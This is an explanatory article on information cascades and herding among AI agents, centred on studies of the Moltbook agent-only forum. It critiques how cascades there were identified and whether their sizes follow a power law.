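# Information cascades among AI agents: how far messages spread and what repeated exposure does

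## What is an information cascade among AI agents?

An information cascade, in the broad sense, is a chain in which someone adopts a phrase, claim, habit or instruction, others come across it and adopt it in turn, and the chain ends when nobody new joins. Social scientists have long studied such chains among people, in strikes, fashions and rumours. When AI agents read and answer one another, an item can also spread from agent to agent without passing through a person.

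An AI agent is a program in which a language model reads input, decides what to do and acts, for example by posting a message. The model works only from the text that the surrounding software puts into its context window, the stretch of text it can take in at one time. This may include a prompt from the agent's owner, a feed of recent posts, a thread of comments, or a file that many agents read. A cascade requires only that what one agent writes appears in a second agent's context window, and that the second agent's answer appears in a third's.

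Much of the evidence on large groups of agents comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site that opened in January 2026, where only AI agents take part and people watch. According to *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026), the site builds on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, and each agent uses one or more language models, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) report in *Form Without Function* that, by default, an agent fetches an instruction file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follows it to check the feed and perhaps comment or write a new post. Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, inspected the software that assembles the model's input and found that it includes the agent's identity files, standing instructions and stored memory as well as other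 agents' posts.

The instruction file reaches all the agents from one place, so a change to it is a broadcast rather than a cascade, though the two can look alike from outside. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that daily posts on Moltbook fell by half after a redesign of the file at the beginning of March 2026. Many agents changed their behaviour together without picking up the change from one another.

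### One message, five agents

Suppose that agent A posts a tip: "Keep a list of the commands that failed." Agent B sees the post in its feed and repeats the tip in its own post. Agent C saw A's post and didn't repeat the tip, but when B's post appears half an hour later, C repeats it in a comment. Agent D has seen the tip only in C's comment, and repeats it too. Agent E reads A's post, B's post and C's comment but never repeats the tip.

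A is the *seed*, the agent that starts the cascade (the word can also refer to A's post). An *adoption* is an agent's first use, sharing or acceptance of the item, so if B repeats the tip every day for a week, that is still one adoption. An *exposure* is one occasion when an agent could see the item before adopting it.

| Agent | Saw the tip from | Exposures | Adopted? | Place in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
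| A | nobody | 0 | yes | seed |
| B | A | 1 | yes | under A |
| C | A, then B | 2 | yes | under B |
| D | C | 1 | yes | under C |
| E | A, B and C | 3 | no | none |

The links from A to B, from B to C and from C to D make up the *cascade tree*. The *cascade size* is the number of agents that adopted, here four, counting the seed.

C's place in the tree depends on a convention. C had seen two posts, and the table lists the later one as its source. Listing A's post instead would give a wider, shallower tree of the same size. Researchers usually know less than this, because a public record of posts shows who wrote what and when, but not what each agent had read. If B had come up with the tip independently, the cascade of four would really be two cascades, one of size one starting from A and one of size three starting from B.

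### Herding: the economists' cascade

In economics the term has a narrower meaning. Two 1992 papers independently showed how sensible people who watch one another can all make the same mistake. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of two neighbouring restaurants, the first of which has slightly better prior odds of being the good one, 51 to 49. A hundred people arrive one at a time, each with an equally reliable private tip. Ninety-nine of the tips favour the second restaurant, but the one person whose tip favours the first restaurant arrives before everyone else and chooses it. The next person's tip is cancelled out by that choice, so she follows the prior odds and chooses the first restaurant too. She would have done so whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All hundred people end up in what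 is almost certainly the worse restaurant.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) introduced the term "informational cascade" for a situation in which an individual's action does not depend on that individual's private information. Its basic model, which is simple enough to work by hand, can be applied to agents judging a claim that is initially as likely to be true as false. The agents decide one at a time, and each runs a private check that gives the right answer 70% of the time. Each agent sees whether earlier agents accepted or rejected the claim, but not the results of their checks. If its evidence is evenly balanced, it tosses a coin.

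Say the claim is true. The first agent goes by its check. The second agent copies the first if its own check agrees, and tosses the coin if it does not. So after two agents:

- both have accepted, correctly, with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595;
- both have rejected, wrongly, with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195;
- they have split with probability 0.21.

A third agent then sees two acceptances and gets a negative result from its own check. That combination has probability 0.595 × 0.3 = 0.1785 if the claim is true and 0.195 × 0.7 = 0.1365 if it is false. The claim is therefore still more likely to be true, by about 57% to 43%, and the agent accepts it despite its own check. It would also have accepted after a positive check, so its choice adds nothing to what the fourth agent knows. The fourth agent therefore faces the same calculation and accepts whatever its own check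 shows, as does every agent after it. If the first two agents split, their choices cancel and the third decides as though it were first.

The chance that no herd has formed after ten agents is 0.21 to the fifth power, or about 0.0004, so practically every line ends in a herd. The share of herds that are correct is 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195), or about 0.753. About a quarter of populations therefore settle on the wrong answer, although every member reasoned correctly. A lone agent would be right 70% of the time, so observing predecessors adds about five percentage points. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) points out that later agents would come close to certainty if agents published their checks as well as their verdicts. It also stresses that such a herd is fragile, because one public report, no more reliable than a single private check,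 can be enough to make the next agent's own evidence count again.

The model assumes that an agent always picks the better-supported option, however slim the margin. Srivathsan, Cranefield and Pitt (2021), in *A Bayesian model of information cascades*, simulated agents that choose randomly, with probabilities weighted by the evidence. Herds still formed when private signals were right 80% or 90% of the time. With weaker signals, the population often only leaned towards one option. Language models normally sample their output from a probability distribution, so this version may describe them better.

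The evidence so far is that real language models often herd. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave nine models a private clue and the verdicts of one to three advisers, then estimated how much weight the models gave each source. An ideal reasoner would give every source a weight of 1. When each clue and verdict was right only 55% of the time, the models gave the advisers a weight of more than 1.55 and their own clue 0.81. When the sources were right 67% or 70% of the time, the models gave all of them too little weight, so they relied on the advisers most when the advisers were least reliable. However, each level of reliability came with its own story (a diagnosis, a court case, an investment), which could explain some of the difference. The advisers' verdicts were also written into the prompts, and no model's answer was passed to the next model.

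In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to earlier agents' choices. They used 13 models, with all the agents in a population running on the same model, and had the agents choose among 48 songs generated for the experiment. Each agent picked four songs by title, read the lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. In some runs, agents could see how many earlier agents had recommended each song. In every population, seeing these counts shifted choices away from those the agents made independently. The average shift was about nine times as large as among the human participants in a classic experiment with the same structure when titles appeared in random order, and four times as large when the most recommended songs came first. Later choices moved back towards the songs' independent appeal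 in 15 of the 16 human groups, but not regularly among the language models.

The multiples are rough because the human participants listened to different songs and downloaded them. More capable models herded less. Taste in songs has no correct answer, so this is herding in a looser sense than the 1992 one. Still, the agents had some basis of their own for choosing, and they followed the running totals instead.

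### The network sense, and two kinds of contagion

Network scientists use "information cascade" for any chain of adoptions, whatever the reason for each one. The five agents above formed a cascade in this sense, as do the simulated agents in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026). In the simulation, a few seed agents share a post, and the software asks their contacts whether they will share it too. If an agent declines, the software asks it again only when more of its contacts have shared the post. The cascade ends when a round brings no new sharers.

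The two senses overlap, but neither contains the other. A catchphrase can spread through a thousand agents that had no evidence to ignore. An agent herds when it would have done the same even if its own evidence had pointed the other way. A list of who posted after whom cannot establish what the agent would have done. From here on, "cascade" has the network meaning, and "herding", Banerjee's word, refers to the economists' case.

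Within the network sense, the main theoretical divide is over how many sources someone needs to hear an item from before passing it on. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, call a contagion *simple* if contact with a single source can be enough, and *complex* if it needs reinforcement from several sources. A football score spreads as a simple contagion, since nobody needs to hear it from a second friend before repeating it. The paper's examples of complex contagions include joining a risky protest and believing a bizarre urban legend, which seems less likely to be one person's invention when different people tell it.

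The distinction depends on the number of sources, not the number of exposures. A simple contagion may take several exposures, each with an independent chance of succeeding, just as someone can sit beside a colleague with a cold all week and catch it on Friday. Agent C adopted the tip at its second exposure, which came from a second source. Perhaps C needed two sources, or perhaps each post had a moderate chance of working and the second happened to succeed. We can't tell which from one case. We would need records from many agents showing how many times, and from how many sources, each one saw the item.

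### How AI agents differ from people

Economists and sociologists built these ideas for people, and AI agents depart from them in at least three ways.

Many agents share a model, so they can end up alike without any transmission between them. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market in which the agents that choose carriers have the same built-in leanings and do not observe one another, so "the cascade is complete at t = 0". Similarly, a phrase that appears in a hundred posts may have arisen separately in each. A shared model also makes a second opinion less valuable. The herding model assumes that private signals err independently, and the urban legend gains credibility because different people tell it, but five copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

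Agents' memory is also shorter, or at least patchier. OpenClaw stores an agent's memory as plain text files, and the model retains only what it has written to disk. In the experiments of *Agents of Chaos* (2026), continuity between sessions was fairly unreliable. The files don't usually hold a full browsing history, so an agent may retain nothing from a post it read yesterday, even though a researcher would count it as an exposure. Dube and colleagues suggest that what looks like social learning on Moltbook may be "short-horizon contextual conditioning", meaning that agents respond to whatever is in the context window at that moment. But the site keeps old posts, so an item can resurface after every agent has forgotten it.

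The third difference is that researchers can directly measure how likely an agent is to adopt in a given situation. Baumann and Starnini asked a language model the same question 200 times, getting a fresh answer each time, for every combination of post, number of contacts and number of contacts who had shared. A person cannot give 200 fresh answers to the same question, so researchers mostly have to infer this likelihood from records of people's behaviour. Baumann and Starnini's measurements apply to the one small model they used, with a short prompt and no memory. An agent on Moltbook also uses its owner's private configuration files, which outsiders cannot read.

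Researchers have nonetheless looked for large-scale cascades among agents on Moltbook, and two findings from there are the main ones to test. In *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, Yee and Koh (2026) reported that cascade sizes follow a power law, meaning that most cascades stay small and a few grow enormously larger. They also reported saturating adoption, in which repeated exposure to an item makes an agent more likely to adopt it, but each exposure adds less than the one before.

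## How were cascades on Moltbook identified, and do they show copying?

Agents on Moltbook post in topic forums called submolts, vote on posts, and reply to posts and to one another's comments. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers the site from its launch on 27 January to 6 October 2026, with about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from 184,909 active agents. Most of those agents came early, and the number active in a week peaked near 124,000 during the launch before falling by more than a factor of ten. Meta bought the site in March, according to a Reuters report that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite. By October, agents were still writing roughly 10,000 posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents were joining daily.

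The two findings discussed here come from Yee and Koh's study, which covers only Moltbook's launch period. Its data include 90,704 active agents and about 2.73 million interactions from 28 January to 20 February. De Marzo and colleagues found that some of the patterns from those first weeks later disappeared.

### From shared phrases to cascades

Yee and Koh had no record of one agent copying another, so they looked for shared wording. They counted a cascade when the same phrase of two to five words appeared in posts by at least two agents, and took the earliest post as its seed. They also looked for agents that shared the same piece of code or adopted the same stylistic habit.

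| Type of cascade | What had to match | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Textual | A phrase of two to five words | 10,000 |
| Skill | A code module with identical content | 317 |
| Behavioural | A habit of formatting, emoji use or thread structure | 6 |

The 10,323 cascades contain 8,585,511 adoption events, an average of about 832 each. Since 97% of the cascades are textual, the findings are mainly about phrases.

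One copied sentence can produce many of these cascades. The tip from the earlier example, "Keep a list of the commands that failed", contains 22 different phrases of two to five words, including "of the" and "a list of". The method is supposed to pick out distinctive phrases, but it isn't clear how distinctive a phrase has to be to count.

Yee and Sharma (2026), in *Molt Dynamics*, report another version of the same study, with the same dates, agents and totals. They require five adopters for a textual cascade, whereas Yee and Koh require two. The stricter rule should find fewer cascades, yet both versions report exactly 10,000. Perhaps the software kept only the 10,000 most widespread phrases, which would explain both the round number and why the threshold made no difference. Yee and Sharma don't mention a cap, but their median cascade size of 158 is remarkably high if the data include every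 phrase used by at least five agents.

They also report a mean size of 322.5, well under half of 832, most likely because the 8.6 million events count every use of a phrase, while cascade size counts each agent once. If so, the largest cascade, at 48,858, included 54% of the agents in the sample. A phrase that more than half the agents used within three weeks is probably either ordinary English or part of something that all the agents received.

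Neither version defines how exposures were counted, although the finding about repeated exposure depends on that count. Yee and Sharma refer only to an agent's "cumulative exposures", which could mean every earlier post on the site that contained the phrase, only those in submolts where the agent was active, or only those by agents it had replied to. For an agent that joined in the third week, the first method might count thousands of exposures and the third might count none. None of these methods would show what was in the agent's context window.

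The public archive behind the study was also incomplete, so its earliest post may not be the earliest on the site. *Interaction Theater* (2026) combined an early copy of the archive with two other collections of Moltbook data. The copy held 213,924 of the roughly 800,000 posts in the combined set, and 125,618 of the copy's posts were in neither of the other collections, so all three were missing many posts.

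### Same words, different causes

Shared wording is evidence of copying only if the agents would not have written the same words independently. They often would have, because many of them share a model and all of them write ordinary English.

Agents on Moltbook also read the same instruction file, which the site supplies. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) examined the phrase "my human", which agents use for their owners. It appeared in 17.2% of content before the site went down on 31 January and in 4.4% after the restart. Li traced the phrase to the instruction file, which suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today". Yee and Koh's rule would count "my human" as a large cascade seeded by whichever agent posted it first. Only 2.46% of posts closely followed the file's suggested topics, so the file explains little of what agents wrote about, though it may explain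 more of their vocabulary.

According to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), seven templates made up 16.1% of all messages, and one request for cryptocurrency appeared about 43,500 times. The copies were nearly always exact. A language model that repeats an idea it has just read usually changes some of the words, so exact repetition looks more like a script pasting text or a model stuck in a loop.

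A single campaign could account for a large share of the posts on Moltbook. *Mind Viruses* (2026) excluded every post that mentioned a token called mbc-20, which cut a collection running to 18 March from 1.4 million posts to 0.7 million.

They then searched the remaining posts for explicit requests to be shared, such as "repost this". A keyword filter found about 35,000 candidates, which a language model judge narrowed to about 2,000 posts by some 400 authors. The researchers grouped similar posts and found that one agent or a handful had written most or all of each group, and that other agents had reposted very little. This is the most direct search for contagion on Moltbook so far, and it found hardly any, though a keyword filter would miss phrases that spread without such a request.

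### Who was posting?

Even a real chain of reposts may not result from agents' decisions. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security firm Wiz reported that it got into Moltbook's unsecured database and found about 17,000 people behind 1.5 million registered agents. With an average of 88 agents per person, one owner could start a cascade and supply all its adopters. The average may be quite different among agents that post, since only about 12% of registered accounts ever posted or commented. Fortune (2026) reported that Wiz's researcher could also pose as any agent and edit any existing post.

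Li tried to estimate how much of the activity people had influenced. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, which Li puts at every four hours or more on Moltbook in those weeks, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly even intervals. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean. Li classified accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3% of the accounts were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

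Li also looked for the first post on each of six themes that had drawn attention to the site, and none came from a clearly autonomous account. One of the six was Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion. Yee and Sharma say it emerged among agents without human prompting, but the account Li identifies as its founder posted at irregular times.

However, the percentages are not very reliable. If an agent wakes every four hours and each time posts with probability *p*, its score will be about √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts on half of its wake-ups therefore scores 0.71 and falls in the unclear group. To count as autonomous, it would have to post on more than three-quarters of them. The outage also makes an otherwise perfectly regular agent count as human-influenced, unless the long gap is left out. Twenty gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours, Li's figure for the length of the shutdown,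 give a score of 1.4.

Li checked the method mainly against the restart, when every owner had to log their agent in again. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, against 36.9% overall. Li takes irregular timing as a sign that a person was behind the account. But elsewhere Li writes that the scheduled agents came back before the human operators did. The dates given for the shutdown are also about 68 hours apart, not 44, and the method leaves out the 82% of accounts that posted fewer than five times. It would be unwise to put a figure on human influence from this, or to assume that each adoption was an agent's own choice.

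The evidence of spam is much firmer. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in Li's initial collection, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap between them was 12 seconds. Yee and Sharma describe a limit of 50 comments an hour for each agent, or 4,800 a day for four accounts. These four posted more than 118,000, so the limit can't have been working.

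De Marzo and colleagues dealt with such floods by looking for posts whose comments were mostly duplicates or came from very few accounts. Their filter caught 33,578 posts, only 0.8% of the total, but these held about 10 million comments, roughly half of all those stored. Yee and Sharma discuss how the January outage affected their data but describe no spam filter. Since they looked for shared phrases in posts, floods of comments probably affected their data less than campaigns like the one for mbc-20 did.

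### Copying or resemblance?

Yee and Sharma acknowledge that their associations are not causal, that three weeks is too short to observe lasting norms, and that they cannot separate the agents' behaviour from the effects of voting and posting limits. They also do not know which model each agent runs on, and they note that the mix of models could shape the cascades if some models repeat wording more readily than others. They suggest getting this information from the site's operators or running experiments that control the mix.

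Social scientists have long faced the same problem with people. Friends may behave alike because one influences the other, or because similar people become friends. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes two responses to this problem. Aral and colleagues (2009) developed a method of matching people over time, which compares those exposed to a behaviour with others who were about as likely to adopt it. Shalizi and Thomas (2011) proved that influence and similarity can't, in general, be distinguished using observational data alone, because a hidden trait may affect both whom someone listens to and what they do. On Moltbook, an owner's private instructions are such a trait, and matching can't correct for them because outsiders never see them. For example, an agent told to care about cryptocurrency will both read the cryptocurrency submolts and use their vocabulary.

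Li, Han and colleagues looked for influence in 42 submolts over 18 weeks. The submolts' vocabularies drifted apart, and in many of them the posts grew more alike, as one would expect if agents were picking up the local way of writing. But agents that were active for at least ten of those weeks generally did not become more like one another. Newcomers' first posts were already closer in meaning to the average post in the submolt they joined (0.47, where 1 is the closest possible match) than to the average post in another submolt chosen at random (0.34). Li, Han and colleagues conclude that agents mostly sort themselves into suitable communities and do not adapt to them.

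This is good evidence against slow learning but weaker evidence against copying. An agent may read a submolt just before it first posts there, and its model then writes with those posts in the context window. If the agent copies their wording immediately but later retains nothing from them, its first post will already match the submolt's language, and its later posts will come no closer however long it stays. The data would look much the same if agents instead chose submolts whose language they already used.

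One common check is a placebo test, in which researchers shuffle the times of the posts and see whether the pattern remains. Li and colleagues did this 1,000 times for each submolt. In 22 of the 42 submolts, the real trend towards similarity was steeper than in every shuffled version, so it was very unlikely to be chance. Yet they attributed the trend to turnover among the agents, which shows that a pattern can pass a shuffle test without being contagion. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026), which uses shuffles to study how moods spread on Moltbook, includes a similar caution that shuffles cannot replace real interventions.

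The same test shows that the sizes of the Moltbook cascades are not evidence of copying, whatever shape their distribution has. If a cascade consists of all the agents that used a phrase, shuffling the times changes which post counts as the seed but not the size of the cascade. A phrase used by a thousand agents makes a cascade of a thousand whether they copied it from one another or each came up with it independently.

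Timing could provide some evidence of copying. If agents copy, they should use a phrase unusually often just after it has appeared in a thread where they are active, and this excess should vanish when the times are shuffled. But a new instruction file or a piece of news could produce the same pattern by setting many agents talking about the same thing at once. Comparing these agents with others that were active in the same hour but in different threads would be a better test than shuffling the times.

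Knowing what each agent had read would help more. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) includes data from a small wiki, where the record shows what each agent could have seen before it wrote, though not what it read. Moltbook's public data don't show even that. The agents' owners could log everything that enters the context window. Those logs would show what an agent had seen, but not whether it would have written the same thing anyway.

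To show that agents copy each other, someone would have to assign exposure at random. Moltbook's operators could plant posts containing an invented word and hide them from a randomly chosen half of the agents. The two halves would have much the same mix of models, owners and instructions, so if only the half that could see the posts began using the word, copying would be the obvious explanation. Showing the word once to some agents and five times to others would also measure the effect of repetition.

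## Do cascade sizes on Moltbook follow a power law?

Cascade sizes on Moltbook roughly follow a power law, but probably not exactly. The cascades that Yee and Koh identified are certainly heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are far more common than an exponential law would allow. It is much less clear that they follow a power law in particular. Phrases in ordinary English have a similar distribution without any cascade, so the question matters less than it might seem.

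In a power law, the density of cascades of size *x*, above some minimum size, is proportional to *x* to the power −α. Each doubling of size divides the share of cascades that reach that size by the same factor, 2 to the power α − 1, so large cascades are rarer when α is higher. Yee and Koh estimate α at 2.57, which makes the factor about three. About a third of the cascades that reach 200 agents also reach 400, and about a third of those that reach 10,000 also reach 20,000. Under an exponential law, the share would fall by a fixed factor with every additional 200 agents, and a cascade of 20,000 would practically never happen.

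### How to test for a power law

A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, so many researchers have just drawn the graph and measured the slope. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) showed in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* that this method can be badly wrong. They generated 10,000 whole numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, and a line fitted to the histogram gave an exponent of 1.5. They also plotted samples of 100 values from a power law, an exponential distribution and a lognormal (a distribution in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve), and all three looked roughly straight.

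Their own method, now the standard one, has four steps:

1. **Choose the minimum size, *x*min.** Few real quantities follow a power law all the way down. The method tries each observed size as the minimum, fits a power law to everything from there up, and keeps the minimum that gives the closest fit. Too low a minimum biases the exponent, and too high a minimum throws away good data.
2. **Estimate the exponent.** The formula is α = 1 + *n* / Σ ln(*x*/*x*min), where the sum runs over the *n* cascades at or above the minimum. The standard error is about (α − 1)/√*n*.
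3. **Measure the misfit.** The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, *D*, is the largest gap at any size between the share of cascades up to that size in the data and the share in the fitted law. (Step 1 uses the same distance to pick the minimum.) To find out whether *D* is too large, the researcher generates a thousand or more artificial datasets from the fitted law, fits each one afresh, and counts how often its *D* is larger than the real one. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if that happens in 10% of cases or fewer.
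4. **Compare it with rivals.** A likelihood ratio gives how many times more probable the data are under the power law than under, say, a lognormal. A further test estimates whether chance alone could have decided which of the two came out ahead.

Suppose the minimum size is 100 agents and five cascades reach it, with sizes of 110, 130, 160, 250 and 900. The logarithms of the sizes divided by 100 add up to 3.94, so α = 1 + 5/3.94 = 2.27, with a standard error of 0.57. The fitted law puts 45% of cascades at 160 agents or fewer, but three of the five, or 60%, are that small. This is the widest gap between the fitted law and the data, so *D* is 0.15. With only five cascades, a gap of that size is far too small to reject a power law.

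A dataset can pass step 3 and still not follow a power law. Clauset and colleagues applied the method to 24 quantities that other researchers had thought might follow one, from earthquakes to surnames. Seventeen passed, but they found the power law truly convincing for only one of them, the frequencies of words in *Moby-Dick*. For nearly all the others they could not rule out a lognormal, which is almost the same curve over realistic ranges.

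### The fit to the Moltbook cascades

Yee and Sharma, who describe the fit in detail, used this method through a standard Python package. They report an exponent of 2.569 with a standard error of 0.016, a minimum of 104 agents and a *D* of 0.020. They compared the power law with three rivals:

| Rival | Log of the likelihood ratio | p-value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6,109.6 | below 0.001 | The power law fits far better |
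| Lognormal | 0.22 | 0.030 | Almost a tie |
| Truncated power law | below 0.001 | 0.997 | No sign of a cutoff |

An exponential distribution clearly does not fit the cascade sizes. If it had the same minimum and mean as the fitted power law, a cascade would have a 0.6% chance of reaching more than 1,040 agents and effectively no chance of reaching 48,858, the size of the largest cascade.

The power law fits only slightly better than the lognormal. A log-ratio of 0.22 means that the data are about 1.25 times as probable under the power law, which is a tiny difference for a dataset of thousands of cascades. The p-value of 0.030 suggests that the difference isn't due to chance, but it doesn't make the difference any larger. Yee and Sharma describe the power law as marginally favoured, but it would be fairer to call the two curves indistinguishable. A lognormal can be made wide enough to look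 like a power law above a given minimum, and the software probably fitted one that wide.

A truncated power law is a power law whose tail eventually falls off exponentially. It includes the pure power law as a special case, so it can't fit worse, and here it fits no better. Cascade sizes must have a cutoff, since no cascade can include more than the 90,704 agents in the sample, but the data don't show where it begins.

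In step 3, Yee and Sharma take a *D* of 0.020 as a sign of a good fit, but they omit the important figure, which is how often a true power law would produce a *D* that large. We can estimate this from their other figures. If their standard error of 0.016 is (α − 1)/√*n*, where *n* is the number of cascades at or above the minimum size, then *n* is (1.569/0.016)², or about 9,600. (Rounding in the standard error allows anything from 9,000 to 10,200.) In *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, Goldstein, Morris and Yen simulated thousands of true power laws to find how large *D* gets by chance. With 10,000 values, *D* exceeded 0.0117 only once in a thousand times.

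The simulations behind the table used power laws that start at 1, so the table does not quite fit a minimum of 104. But the ordinary Kolmogorov-Smirnov formula, which rejects too rarely when the exponent is estimated from the same data, also gives a p-value of only about 0.001 for a *D* of 0.020. Taken at face value, the data are inconsistent with an exact power law.

The evidence against a power law may be weaker than these calculations suggest, because they all assume independent cascades. One copied sentence can produce about twenty overlapping phrases that spread together. If the 9,600 cascades contained only as much information as 500 independent ones, a *D* of 0.020 would be ordinary under a power law, and the standard error would be about 0.07, more than four times the published figure. There is also some dispute about the method itself. *A practical recipe to fit discrete power-law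 distributions* (Corral, Deluca and Ferrer-i-Cancho, 2012) points out that it can reject data simulated from a true power law, and proposes a simpler way to choose the minimum.

A *D* of 0.020 means that the fitted curve is never off by more than two percentage points, so it describes most of the cascades quite well.

### Where are the small cascades?

If about 9,600 cascades have at least 104 agents, they make up 93% of the 10,323 in the study. The median also suggests that nearly all cascades reach this minimum, because the fitted power law predicts a median of 162 agents for those that do, close to the measured median of 158 for all cascades.

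If the fitted law continued down to five agents, the fewest that Yee and Sharma's rule allows, there would be about 1.1 million cascades. This strengthens the suspicion that the software kept only the 10,000 most widespread phrases, the last of which would have had about a hundred users. If so, the minimum of 104 is simply where the list ends, not a size at which phrases begin to spread differently. These data can't show that most cascades stay small, because the small ones are missing, though the claim may well be true.

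The averages also suggest that the 832 adoption events per cascade include repeated uses by the same agent. The mean of a power law is *x*min × (α − 1)/(α − 2), which here is about 287 agents. An average of 832 agents would require an exponent of about 2.14, well outside any plausible margin of error.

Yee and Sharma report a mean size of 322.5, which is much closer to 287 but still about 36 higher. The largest cascade accounts for only about 5 of that 36. Making up the whole difference would take seven more cascades of that size, or a larger number of medium-sized ones. The real distribution therefore seems to have somewhat more in its upper part than the fitted law predicts, which agrees with the result from *D*.

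### What an exponent of 2.57 means

Small changes in the exponent α greatly change the share of adoptions that come from the largest cascades. In a pure power law with α above 2, the largest fraction *q* of cascades accounts for a share *q* to the power (α − 2)/(α − 1) of all adoptions. The table shows this share for the top 1% of cascades.

| Exponent α | Mean, as a multiple of the minimum | Chance of passing ten times the minimum | Share held by the top 1% |
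|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 2.0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 2.57 | 2.8 | 2.7% | 19% |
| 2.22 | 5.5 | 6.0% | 44% |
| 2.00 | infinite | 10% | approaches 100% as the sample grows |
| 1.80 | infinite | 16% | approaches 100% as the sample grows |

With an exponent of 2.57, the largest 1% of cascades would be about a hundred cascades, each with more than roughly 1,950 agents. They would account for 19% of adoptions, a large share for so few cascades, but smaller cascades would still account for most of the total. With an exponent of 2.22, which De Marzo and colleagues found for comments on Moltbook, the top 1% would account for 44%.

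The mean is finite whenever α is above 2, but the variance is finite only when α is above 3. On Moltbook, the number of agents limits both, so neither is actually infinite. In practice, the measured variance never stabilizes as data accumulate, because it depends mostly on the few largest cascades seen so far. An average from the first week is a poor guide to the second, and the usual margins of error for an average are too narrow.

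Yee and Sharma note that 2.57 is within the range of 2 to 3 that is typical of information cascades among people, and suggest that the dynamics may be similar. This is weak evidence, because many unrelated quantities have exponents in the same range. Clauset and colleagues give 2 to 3 as typical of power laws in general, and their estimates include 2.37 for the populations of US cities, 2.3 for the number of customers affected by power cuts and 2.5 for surnames.

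### Ordinary phrases have heavy tails too

A more serious problem is that nearly all of these cascades are phrases, and phrase frequencies are heavy-tailed in any large body of text. The best-known case is Zipf's law for single words, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) describes two equivalent forms of the law. The exponent is about 1 when frequency is plotted against rank, and about 2 when the number of words with each frequency is plotted against that frequency.

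The second kind of exponent is the one to compare with α. If the word at rank *r* has a frequency proportional to *r* to the power −β, the number of words that appear at least *f* times is proportional to *f* to the power −1/β, so β converts to α = 1 + 1/β.

Ha, Sicilia-Garcia and colleagues, in *Extension of Zipf's Law to Words and Phrases*, measured β for phrases in the *Wall Street Journal* from 1987 to 1989. Silva and Cunha (2021), in *A Model for Predicting n-gram Frequency Distribution in Large Corpora*, estimated it from 1.1 billion words of English Wikipedia. Converting both sets of results gives these values of α:

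| Length of phrase | *Wall Street Journal* (Ha and colleagues) | Wikipedia (Silva and Cunha) |
|---|---|---|
| Two words | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Three words | 3.0 to 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Four words | 3.4 to 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Five words | 3.4 to 3.9 | 2.2 |

Two-word phrases should dominate any list of the most widespread phrases. In the *Wall Street Journal*, the tenth most common word pair appeared 55,014 times, more often than the most common three-word sequence. The newspaper's exponent for word pairs is 2.5, very close to the 2.57 from Moltbook. Pairs like "of the" are common in the newspaper without spreading from one reporter to another, so the Moltbook exponent alone doesn't show that phrases spread between agents.

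The match shouldn't be taken too seriously, since the Wikipedia figures are lower. Silva and Cunha fitted their model to rare phrases, while Ha and colleagues fitted straight lines to whole curves that are only approximately straight. But the exponents from the two sources range from about 2.0 to 3.9, and ordinary language alone could produce any exponent in that range.

Linguists count every occurrence of a phrase, while cascade size counts each agent only once, which should lower the totals for the most common phrases. Yee and Koh also looked for distinctive phrases, and a strict filter would have removed phrases like "of the". But one phrase reached more than half of the agents, so the filter was probably not very strict.

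The Zipf explanation also doesn't rule out copying, which can produce heavy tails by itself. The agents that wrote on a small wiki in June 2026 chose their own usernames, and De Marzo and colleagues found that the 1,201 names were built from only 256 different pieces, such as "Scout" and "Helper". A few pieces were extremely common, and a simple model in which each newcomer mostly copies pieces from recent names reproduced the distribution well. We would therefore expect a heavy tail whether or not agents copied phrases from one another.

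A useful comparison would be to have the same models write a similar number of posts on the same topics without seeing one another's, then run the same search for shared phrases. If the isolated agents produced the same distribution, cascades would not be needed to explain the Moltbook result. If the Moltbook tail were much heavier, some of the excess might come from copying, although shared instruction files and spam could also contribute.

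### Comments per post over eight months

Comments are easier to count than cascades because the site records which post each one belongs to. The number of comments on a post measures how much attention the post attracted, but not whether any of the commenters adopted anything, and an agent that comments ten times is counted ten times. Comment counts still provide a separate measure of how unequal activity on Moltbook is, and they cover a much longer period.

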